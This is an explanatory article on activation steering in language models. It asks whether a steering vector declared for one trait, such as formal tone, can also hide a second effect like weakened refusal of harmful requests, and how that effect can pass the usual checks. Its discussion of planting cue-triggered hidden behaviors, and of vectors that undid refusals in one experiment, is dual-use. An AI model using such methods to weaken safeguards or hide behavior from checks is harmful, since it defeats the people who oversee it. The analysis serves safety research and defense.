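# Can a single steering direction in a language model hide a second behavior?

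## What is a steering direction, and what would it mean for one to hide a second behavior?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A user picks a trait, such as a formal tone, computes a list of numbers that corresponds to that trait inside the model, and adds the list to the model's internal state as it produces text. The list is called a steering direction or steering vector. Its declared behavior is the trait its maker says it controls. Researchers have built steering vectors for refusal, honesty, flattery of the user, writing style and much else.

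Steering takes little compute and often works, but a vector added to change one trait can change others too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that becomes more concise but also comes across as less expert. Readers notice that quickly, but they are less likely to notice a change in how readily the model refuses dangerous requests, because most users never send one. Almost everything known about the problem comes from open models with roughly 2 to 35 billion parameters, which anyone can download, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

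### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and every layer revises it. Google's Gemma-3-4B, a small model, has 34 layers. An activation is the list at one layer for one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

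The layers do not overwrite the list. Each one reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write one layer's contribution as

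h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part, a small network inside the layer, transforms what is there. The stream has hundreds of dimensions (numbers per token) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until some later layer removes it.

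Steering uses the same operation. An outside program adds a vector to the stream partway through the layers, and every later layer reads the sum. Nothing in the sum marks which part came from outside. The later layers include those that affect whether the model answers at all, as well as those that affect tone.

### Building the vector

Take a vector for formal tone as a running example. Its maker collects contrastive pairs, which are matched texts with and without the trait: the same question with a formal answer and with a casual one, say. The maker runs all the texts through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and averages them separately for the two groups. The steering direction v is the difference:

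v = (average activation on formal texts) − (average activation on casual texts)

When the model later writes something, the program replaces each activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Shrink the activations to three numbers to see the arithmetic. If the formal texts average (5, 2, 1) and the casual ones (2, 2, 3), then v is (3, 0, −2), and a strength of 0.5 shifts every activation by (1.5, 0, −1). (In a real model a trait does not normally sit in one coordinate; it spreads over many.)

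Researchers usually steer at a layer near the middle of the model. Ong and colleagues steered at layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B and at layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, at every token of the prompt and the answer. A negative strength pushes the model the other way, so a formal-tone vector becomes a casual-tone vector. Strength values are not directly comparable across settings. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, scaled all their vectors to length 1 and then needed a strength of 100 on one model and 2.5 on another to get comparable results.

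Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the best single vector as measured by squared error. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations of a matched pair, the v that minimizes the expected value of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is the expected value of h₊ − h₋, because a mean minimizes average squared distance. They also compared ways of constructing the vector on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. When they steered toward refusal, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 88% with the mean difference, 79% with a vector taken from a trained classifier, and 64% with one taken from the main axis of variation among the differences.

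"Best" here means best at reproducing the whole average difference between the two sets of texts, including any unwanted parts. Suppose the formal answers came from manuals and official letters, which supply what the reader asked for, while the casual ones came from chat logs in which an assistant often wrote "sorry, can't help with that". The two sets then differ in both tone and refusal, and the subtraction keeps both differences. Good pairing is supposed to prevent this by making everything except the trait cancel, provided the two texts in each pair match in everything else. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the two means, so pairing does not change the arithmetic.

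The other main kind of steering direction comes from training. The maker starts with some vector, scores how well the steered model meets a stated goal, and repeatedly adjusts the vector along the gradient, the slope that shows which small change would improve the score. According to Barez and colleagues, the goal may be to raise performance on a task or to suppress unwanted outputs, and training is more flexible than averaging but usually takes much more computation. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, supports both kinds of direction. Because a trained vector is selected for its score, it need not reflect any average difference between texts, and the score doesn't measure any behavior that the maker left out of the goal.

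### The refusal direction

Researchers have studied refusal more than any other second behavior, partly because it matters for safety and partly because it has its own steering direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They repeated this for every layer and for several token positions just after the instruction. The candidate that controlled refusal best is the refusal direction. They found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

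The refusal direction is less unified than its name suggests. Joad and colleagues built separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests for things a model cannot do. Most of these directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). Adding any one of them raised refusals on all kinds of prompts, including harmless ones, but removing the safety-related direction left much of the other kinds of refusal in place. The refusal direction therefore strongly affects whether these models refuse, but it does not fully describe refusal in them.

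If the formal-tone vector v points partly against the refusal direction, then adding v also subtracts some of the refusal direction. The user cannot increase the formal tone without also subtracting more refusal, because α multiplies the whole vector.

### Vectors that other people made

This matters mainly because many users don't build their own vectors from texts they chose. A steering vector is a small file that is easy to share, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where people already do so. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, carries ready-made vectors for several popular open models, including Llama-3 and Mixtral. Two Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, let users build vectors from texts and apply them to a model. The company Goodfire has sold steering as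 a service. All this activity is still small compared with the sharing of models themselves.

Using someone else's vector takes a single command-line option in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. The program's manual page in Debian Linux lists further options to set the strength, choose the range of layers, and load several vectors at once. A companion tool, *cvector-generator*, makes new vectors. Researchers also publish theirs. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) announces the release of its trained vectors and the dataset behind them.

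Someone who downloads the formal-tone vector therefore relies on another person's choice of texts and layer, and often their choice of strength. They may also be relying on that person's tests.

### The usual checks

Four checks are common, though few people run all of them.

The most obvious check is whether steering changes the declared trait. Ong and colleagues had a separate language model score the trait, and they counted a direction as validated only if steering significantly shifted that score the intended way. Of the 67 behaviors they tried, 15 failed this test on each of two Gemma models and 20 failed it on Qwen2.5-7B.

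Users also check whether the text stays coherent and on topic, since steering too strongly ruins it. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 different behaviors and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for the behavior, coherence and relevance. As they increased the steering strength, the behavior typically grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering, against about 88 when they asked for the behavior in the prompt instead.

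The next check is general benchmarks, such as exam questions and arithmetic problems, which show whether the model has lost ability. Someone may also check whether the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is normal for that model and layer, because an unusually long vector changes the model's activations more than its stated strength suggests. Length is weak evidence of anything else, though. Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well the resulting vector steered. Two vectors of equal length can also point in entirely different directions.

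The formal-tone vector passes all four tests. The model's answers become formal, read well and are of ordinary length, and its exam scores hold because an exam contains nothing to refuse. But no one has measured refusal. Such limited testing is close to normal practice. Ong and colleagues observe that researchers usually test for side effects on a small set of hand-picked measures. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector raises no error when it stops working. It also raises no error when it works but changes a second behavior.

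### When a second behavior counts as concealed

A steering direction conceals a second behavior when three things are true together:

1. The declared behavior works at the strength in use.
2. Some other behavior changes by an amount that matters.
3. The checks that people actually ran on the direction do not reveal the change.

If the declared behavior failed, the user would discard the vector, and any second behavior would no longer matter. The definition says "an amount that matters" because any push on the residual stream changes something, and most of those changes are trivial. How large a change matters depends on how the model is used. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the formal-tone vector lowers that to 70 (the figures are invented). That drop would be serious for a public chatbot, but might not be for a tool that only rewrites its owner's letters.

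What counts as another behavior is not always obvious. Formal writing has longer sentences and fewer contractions, and most people would call those part of the tone. More hedging is a borderline case. Refusing fewer dangerous requests is clearly another behavior, which is one reason it makes a good example.

Under the last of the three conditions, whether a vector hides a second behavior depends on which tests the user runs. The same vector can hide its effect from one team but not from another that happened to include harmful requests in its tests. Once someone has measured the change, it is a side effect and no longer hidden from that person. Any vector hides everything from a user who tests nothing, so the four standard checks matter as a baseline. The interesting cases are the second behaviors that a user would miss even after running all of them.

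The definition does not depend on intent either. The formal-tone vector may weaken refusal because its maker happened to take the casual texts from an unsuitable source, or because someone chose or altered the texts for that purpose or trained the vector toward both goals at once. The vector's values could be much the same either way, but the two cases call for different evidence. If the effect is accidental, nobody has adjusted the vector to pass the checks, and better-matched pairs of texts may well remove the effect. Someone who plants a behavior can run the checks first and adjust the vector until it passes, so a test that catches most accidental effects may be poor at catching planted ones.

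Hidden behaviors also differ in when they show. In the simpler case, the second behavior is always there, but nobody has tested for it. A tester who tries the formal-tone vector only on emails and cover letters won't see that it weakens refusal, because those prompts contain nothing to refuse. Adding a few dozen harmful requests would reveal the problem at once. For this reason, Ong and colleagues ran every vector on six sets of prompts, including one of borderline-harmful requests.

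A second behavior is harder to detect when it needs a cue, some feature of the input that switches it on. For example, the formal-tone vector might affect refusal only when the request contains a particular phrase. A tester could then send a thousand harmful requests without the phrase, see the usual 95% refused, and reasonably conclude that the vector was safe.

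## Why is there room for two behaviors in one direction?

A steering direction for Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Someone checking it looks at perhaps five scores, and many different lists give the same five scores. Some of those lists also weaken refusal. A second behavior can fit into a direction because there are far more numbers than checks. How easily this happens by accident depends on how language models fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions.

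### Features share dimensions

A feature is a property that a model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers often assume that every feature has its own direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. With 4,096 features or fewer, all these directions could be perpendicular, and pushing an activation along one would not change it along the others. Models probably represent many more features than that, so some of the directions must overlap.

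Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how the extra features can fit. Superposition is their name for a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. They made artificial inputs x with five features, had a tiny network squeeze each input into two numbers, and trained it to recover the original five with the formula

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the five feature directions, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

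Neighboring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, and the remaining pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature has value 1 and the others are absent, reading along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The last four readings are interference, because those features are absent. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can remove the 0.31s, though it also shrinks the true reading. This method fails when several features are present together, so it is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

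The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share a single dimension but point in opposite directions, each present with probability p. A decoder with a ReLU makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability p². For p = 5%, it recovers about 95% of the variance in each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

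Real models have far more room. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. There is also a floor. Shi and colleagues give the Welch bound, which says that among N directions in m dimensions at least one pair must overlap by

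√((N − m) / (m(N − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this also comes to about 1/64. So superposition forces some overlap, but every overlap can be tiny.

Strong steering can make even a tiny overlap between directions matter. A network may learn to filter out interference of the size it normally encounters, but the user of a steering vector can make the interference larger. With a vector of length 1 at a strength of 100, as Joad and colleagues used on one model, a feature with a cosine of only 1/64 to the steering direction receives a push of about 1.6. Whether this matters depends on how large that feature's values usually are. This is a reason to expect many small side effects from strong steering, but it doesn't explain a large drop in refusal, which would normally need a larger overlap. Elhage and colleagues also called it "very unclear what to generalize" from their small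 networks to real ones.

### How much a second behavior costs

Superposition isn't even necessary for a second behavior. Let f be a direction of length 1 for formal tone, let r be a perpendicular direction of length 1 that weakens refusal, and mix them:

v = af + br, with a² + b² = 1

The condition on a and b keeps v at length 1, so a and b are the cosines of v with f and r. If b is 0.3, a is √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.954. At a strength of 10, v pushes the model 9.5 toward formality and 3 against refusal. A maker who wants the full 10 toward formality has to raise the strength by about 5%.

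| Cosine with the second direction | Cosine with the declared direction | Extra strength that restores the full declared push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0.714 | 40% |

The squared cosines of a vector with any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If a vector's squared cosine with the formality direction is 0.91, at most 0.09 is left for the other directions. That is enough for a cosine of 0.3 with one other direction, 0.1 with each of nine, or 0.03 with each of a hundred. The first two rows of the table also suggest why a high cosine with a trusted vector is weak reassurance that a vector has no second behavior.

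An overlap of 0.3 would practically never occur by chance between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, since it is 19 times the typical value. But vectors made by averaging activations are more likely to overlap, because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, counted about 59 such directions in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If two steering vectors pointed at random within 59 dimensions, their typical cosine would be 0.13, and roughly one pair in fifty would have a cosine of at least 0.3, positive or negative. This estimate is rough, because the count depends on the chosen cutoff and activations do not vary equally along all 59 directions. Still, it would not be surprising if one of a few dozen averaged vectors pointed noticeably toward or away from refusal.

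This arithmetic assumes that the effects of two directions add up inside the model, and they may not. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* reported in 2024 that merging the vectors for several behaviors into one was largely unsuccessful, while adding separate vectors at different places in the model looked promising. This is evidence against one vector producing many behaviors well, but hiding a behavior requires only one extra, which can matter even at partial strength. Still, a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction doesn't guarantee any particular change in refusals.

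### Why the outputs do not determine the vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath approached the problem from the other end. Instead of asking what a vector contains, they asked whether the model's behavior under steering could reveal which vector someone had used. They argue that it cannot. In statistical terms, steering vectors are not identifiable. The argument takes four steps:

1. Treat everything after the steered layer as one function. It takes the activation h and returns o, a list with one score (a logit) for every token the model could write next.
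2. For a small push, replace that function with its slope. The steered scores are then approximately o + αJv, where J, the Jacobian, is a table with one row per token and one column per activation dimension. Each entry records how fast that token's score rises along that dimension.
3. Suppose that some vector u, not itself zero, gives Ju = 0. Then J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.
4. Steering with v + u therefore gives the same scores as steering with v. So does v + 2u, or v − 7u, and so on without end.

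They conclude that a vector's success at making text formal does not prove that it represents formality inside the model. Their argument is about interpreting steering vectors, not safety, and it needs changing to cover hidden behaviors. If Ju is zero on every prompt, u changes no output, and adding it to a vector is harmless. The worrying vectors leave the *tested* scores unchanged but change something else about the output.

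Those are easy to count. Suppose a tester averages five scores over a fixed set of prompts: formality, coherence, relevance, exam accuracy and answer length. For small pushes, each average has its own list of 4,096 slopes, g₁ to g₅, and adding u changes the averages by g₁·u to g₅·u. (The dot means multiplying matching numbers and summing.) To leave all five unchanged, u has to satisfy five linear equations:

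g₁·u = 0, g₂·u = 0, …, g₅·u = 0

Five equations in 4,096 unknowns leave at least 4,091 dimensions of solutions. Let g_R be the list of slopes for refusal of harmful requests. Unless g_R is an exact combination of the five tested lists, some of those solutions change refusal. The most effective one is the part of g_R left after subtracting its overlap with the tested slopes. Even if that overlap is large, with a cosine of 0.6, the remainder keeps 80% of the length of g_R (because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1). So a vector that leaves all five scores unchanged can still change refusal 80% as fast as the best unrestricted vector of the same length.

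Adding more averaged scores hardly helps, because a hundred of them would still leave 3,996 dimensions unconstrained. Which scores the tester picks matters much more. Measuring refusal adds only one equation, but it would detect a hidden effect on refusal. Averaging also discards information. A tester who compared full next-token probabilities on hundreds of prompts, with and without the suspect part of the vector, would have far more equations than unknowns.

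The count holds only for small pushes. At higher strengths the slopes change, so a vector that is neutral for formality at strength 1 may not be at strength 10. The count also doesn't give the size of the second effect, which could be too weak to matter at any reasonable vector length. In practice, the equations only need to hold approximately, because a test can't detect a change smaller than its noise.

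### Is any direction truly without effect?

The null space of J is the set of all vectors u with Ju = 0. For steering vectors, it probably contains only u = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath put the vocabulary of a modern model at about 50,000 tokens and its activations at 2,000 to 8,000 dimensions, so Ju = 0 is about 50,000 equations in a few thousand unknowns. Such a system normally has no solution except u = 0. They acknowledge that J could in principle respond to every dimension, and their argument relies on the effective rank, which counts only the directions with a sizable effect. But a direction with a small effect is not in the null space, and a long enough vector along it will change the output.

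J also differs from prompt to prompt, but the proof uses one u for all prompts, so u would have to lie in the null space of every prompt's J. Even then, this condition covers only the next token. Later tokens also depend on the steered activation through attention, so adding u can affect them even if it doesn't affect the next token.

The evidence for a large null space also comes from outside J. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts, counted the directions along which the activations varied by more than a small threshold, and treated the rest as inert. They counted 57 to 63 directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. They give the inert share as about 94% for Llama and 87% for Qwen, but by their own formula these counts imply nearly 99% and 94%. If each prompt supplies one activation, the 200 activations can vary along at most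 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look inert whatever the model was like.

More seriously, the lack of variation along a direction does not show that the model ignores it. A car's handbrake may not move during an ordinary drive, but pulling it still has an effect. Similarly, the 200 prompts may never move the activations along a direction that would sharply change the output if someone steered along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath list as a limitation that they did not verify that the directions their prompts leave unused are the ones J sends to zero.

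### What the steering tests measured

Their main experiments tested behavior directly on five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait, they built a steering vector v from 50 contrastive pairs and steered both models at the middle layer. They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to v, and steered again. Ready-made classifiers scored the text on 100 new prompts. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and followed the convention that a d below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen.

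These values are about what chance alone would produce, since two independent sets of 100 scores from identical vectors would differ by a d of about 0.11 on average. The added vectors therefore had no clear effect on the trait scores, but they may have been too small to have one. Adding a vector of length 1 to a v of length 10 turns v by less than 6° and leaves a cosine of 0.995 with the original. A random vector also has only a small component along whichever direction would affect the score most. The test shows that small random additions mostly don't harm the declared trait, but someone hiding a behavior would choose the addition carefully and could make it larger.

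Other results fit the equivalence claim less well. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random perpendicular vectors one at a time, the average d was above 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model, and reached 0.29 for sentiment on Qwen. In a separate comparison across kinds of prompts, d rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to make the vectors. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. But d divides by the spread of the scores, so noise should normally make it smaller.

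One appendix does use perpendicular vectors as long as v itself, and it measures the next-token scores directly. Adding such a vector moved those scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, which is evidence against the idea that most of the space is inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead stress that adding a perpendicular vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of equal length. Geometry explains much of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L. Replacing v with an unrelated vector removes one vector of length L and adds another at nearly a right angle to it, which moves the activation by about √2 × L. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, as one would expect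 if v has more effect than a random direction and removing it therefore matters more.

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors in two ways, as the usual average difference and as the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Oddly, text steered with one vector scored much like text steered with the other, with d no higher than about 0.25, even though the cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The lowest cosine was for sentiment on Llama, where d was only 0.19.

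Vectors that point partly in opposite directions can have the same effect on a score, just as two people pulling a sled with ropes more than 90° apart can contribute equally to its forward motion. But a principal component has no natural sign, so the same calculation could have returned the reversed vector. If steering is roughly linear, the reversed vector pushes sentiment the other way, so both versions can match the average-difference vector only if neither changes the score much. A low d could mean that the two vectors are equivalent or that both barely change the classifiers' scores. To tell which, we need to know how far each vector moves the same score from its value without steering, but the reported d values only compare steered texts with each other.

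These objections weaken the claim that nearly all of the activation space does nothing. They don't affect the argument from counting equations, which requires more dimensions than tests but no null space. If a perpendicular vector as long as v left the formality score unchanged while moving the next-token scores this much, it would directly show room for a second behavior. The experiments don't quite show this, because the trait-score tests used additions of length 1 and the next-token tests used longer ones.

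### Eight hundred ways to write code

An informal experiment on a smaller model demonstrates this more directly. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code, even when asked how to build a bomb. He added it at layer 8 and recorded the average activation at layer 16. He then trained a second vector to produce the same layer 16 activations while staying perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The model has 2,048 dimensions, which allows at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular vectors, and the vectors kept producing code into the 800s. Later ones mostly produced refusals or, occasionally, an answer to the dangerous request.

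The new vectors were much longer than the original, with lengths of around 20 compared with 7. When Jacob G-W shrank some of them to length 7, the model stopped writing code and refused as usual. So a check on vector length would separate the new vectors from the original.

The 800 perpendicular vectors cannot all be close copies of a single "code" direction either. By the budget rule, their squared cosines with any one direction add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine is at most 0.035. For vectors of length 20, that means a typical push of at most 0.7 along the shared direction. This small push may be enough to make the model write code, or the nonlinear layers between 8 and 16 may turn different pushes into similar results. One finding favors the first explanation. An average of n perpendicular vectors is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n, and when Jacob G-W multiplied the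 average by √n to undo this, the rescaled average made the model write code again.

Without that correction, the average of the first three vectors made the model start giving bomb-making instructions. The average of the first twenty brought back the refusal. Each of the three vectors passes the test "does it write code?", but a user who ran only that test wouldn't learn that a plain average of them might stop the model from refusing. This result comes from one small model, mostly one prompt, and one person reading the outputs, so it is weak evidence of how common such surprises are. It does show that vectors can share a declared behavior while being as different in direction as vectors can be.

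### Directions that open an unused route

So far the question has been whether a vector does something extra. It may also produce its declared behavior by an unusual route. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, in connection with a method related to steering called activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. Copying along a direction v of length 1 replaces the activation h_B with

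h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Even if the second run now behaves as though it had received the first input, v may not carry the relevant information, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Their example is a network with three internal numbers. Given an input x, it stores (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first number plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which comes to x. The third number normally carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Copying from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers, changes the internal state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output now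 matches the run with input 5, even though the third number has not changed. This happens because the copy picks up the difference between the inputs from the disconnected number and uses it to change the dormant one, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They trained a single direction inside one MLP block so that copying along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. Copying along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while copying the block's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the rest of the model, the effect fell to 13.5%. An exact null space must exist here, because the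 block's 3,072 numbers pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect. Steering vectors usually go into the residual stream, which has no such bottleneck, and Makelov and colleagues considered directions there less prone to the problem.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Its main objection is that correct directions also fail the test. In the three-number network, the third number is by general agreement the right answer, but part of its direction also lies in the null space, because the output depends on a mixture of the second and third numbers. With that part removed, as the test requires, copying from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would label the correct direction an illusion.

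Wu and colleagues also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak. The trained direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they interpreted this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. I don't expect the three-number example to settle the matter for either side because, as both groups recognize, rotating its coordinates can make the "illusory" direction the natural one.

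The idea of a dormant direction is the part of this dispute that helps explain hidden behaviors. Patching along a dormant direction alone has no effect, because the two inputs do not differ along it. Steering can still move activations along that direction, because it adds a vector instead of copying values from another input. How far it moves them depends on how the vector was made. A vector computed as the average difference between two sets of texts has almost no component along a direction in which those texts do not vary, but a trained vector can have a large one if that improves the training objective.

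In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of each trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the model itself produces there. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the other way. In a film-review task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along one trained direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, they removed most of this kind of excess by changing only the training goal, so that it aimed for the natural effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones.

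Trained directions also changed the output at places inside the network where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, and they ran largely through attention, which also matters for behavior that waits for a cue. Tanyel and Ayvaz connect the changes to a distinction Grant and colleagues drew earlier in 2026 between unnatural activations that are harmless, because they differ from natural ones only in ways that do not affect behavior, and those that switch on normally hidden pathways.

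Average-difference vectors do better in this analysis because, under simplifying conditions, copying along one has the same effect as copying the whole activation. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested copying rather than steering, on base models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants, and they say their numbers do not carry over to steering. A trained steering vector could still score well on the declared trait by using a route the model rarely uses, and only further behavioral tests can show what else that route affects.

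## How often does steering one trait change others?

The largest set of such tests comes from Ong and colleagues, who steered toward one behavior at a time and scored the answers on all the others. The 67 behaviors include humor, empathy, using analogies, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. On Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, the average steering vector measurably changed 22 to 33 behaviors besides its own, though most of the changes were small.

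### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues made each vector from about 50 contrastive pairs of prompts. They found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote normal text, and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it. The model answered 96 prompts at each strength, 16 from each of the six sets, and answered each prompt four times. Across 67 behaviors, this made roughly 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

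For each prompt, they fitted a straight line through the scores for behavior j as the strength of vector i increased. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the entry M_ij of the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying it by the width of the vector's range, w_i, gives the total change in score:

Δ_ij = w_i × M_ij

Suppose the formal-tone vector works at strengths from −2 to 2, and the hedging score rises by 0.06 per unit of strength (the figures are invented). Over the full range, the score rises by 4 × 0.06, or 0.24. A user who only makes the text more formal, going from 0 to 2, raises the score by half as much, 0.12.

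Each Gemma model had 52 working vectors, and each vector could affect 66 other behaviors, for a total of 3,432 possible side effects. Testing each one at the usual 5% level would flag about 170 by chance alone. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the flagged effects should be due to chance.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
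|---|---|---|---|
| Possible side effects that passed the test | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points on the scale | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The counts are high partly because the test could typically detect changes as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, though that control covered just six cases. The effects also varied with the steered behavior. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed 9. The effects varied even more with the measured behavior, since some behaviors shift under almost any vector. The measured behavior explains 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with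 5 to 15% for the steered behavior.

A few of the strongest side effects follow almost directly from how the traits are defined. For example, steering toward minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90, and the two traits are defined as near opposites. Ong and colleagues checked whether such pairs inflate the totals and found that pairs which exclude each other in ordinary text are no more common among the flagged effects than among all pairs.

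A second judge from another model family ranked the answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people is less certain. When one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, only four behaviors reached the level of agreement the team had set in advance. The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering changes many things at once, but weaker evidence that each change is labeled correctly.

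### Elaboration against terseness

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Each vector has one number for how strongly it pushes the model toward fuller answers, each measured behavior has one for how strongly it responds, and the product of the two approximates the vector's effect on that behavior. Vectors that push toward fuller answers increase initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching and reduce minimal answers and punchy advertising copy, while vectors that push the other way do the reverse. This is probably why the vector for adding security checks to code also raised initiative by 0.92 points.

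The pattern comes from steering, not just from the judge's habits. When the models wrote without steering, the strongest shared pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance. Answer length alone doesn't account for the pattern either, since it explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects, and the pattern persisted after Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for length.

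Subtracting the pattern shrinks the median side effect to between 0.08 and 0.14 points, close to the limit of what the study could detect. But for 43 to 50% of side effects, most of the change lies outside the pattern, and 80 to 85% of all side effects keep their sign after the subtraction. For four core safety behaviors, more than half of the squared change comes from outside the pattern on the two Gemma models, while about 60% comes from within it on Qwen2.5-7B. A Gemma user therefore can't treat longer or shorter answers as a reliable sign that safety behavior has changed.

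### Which safety behaviors change together

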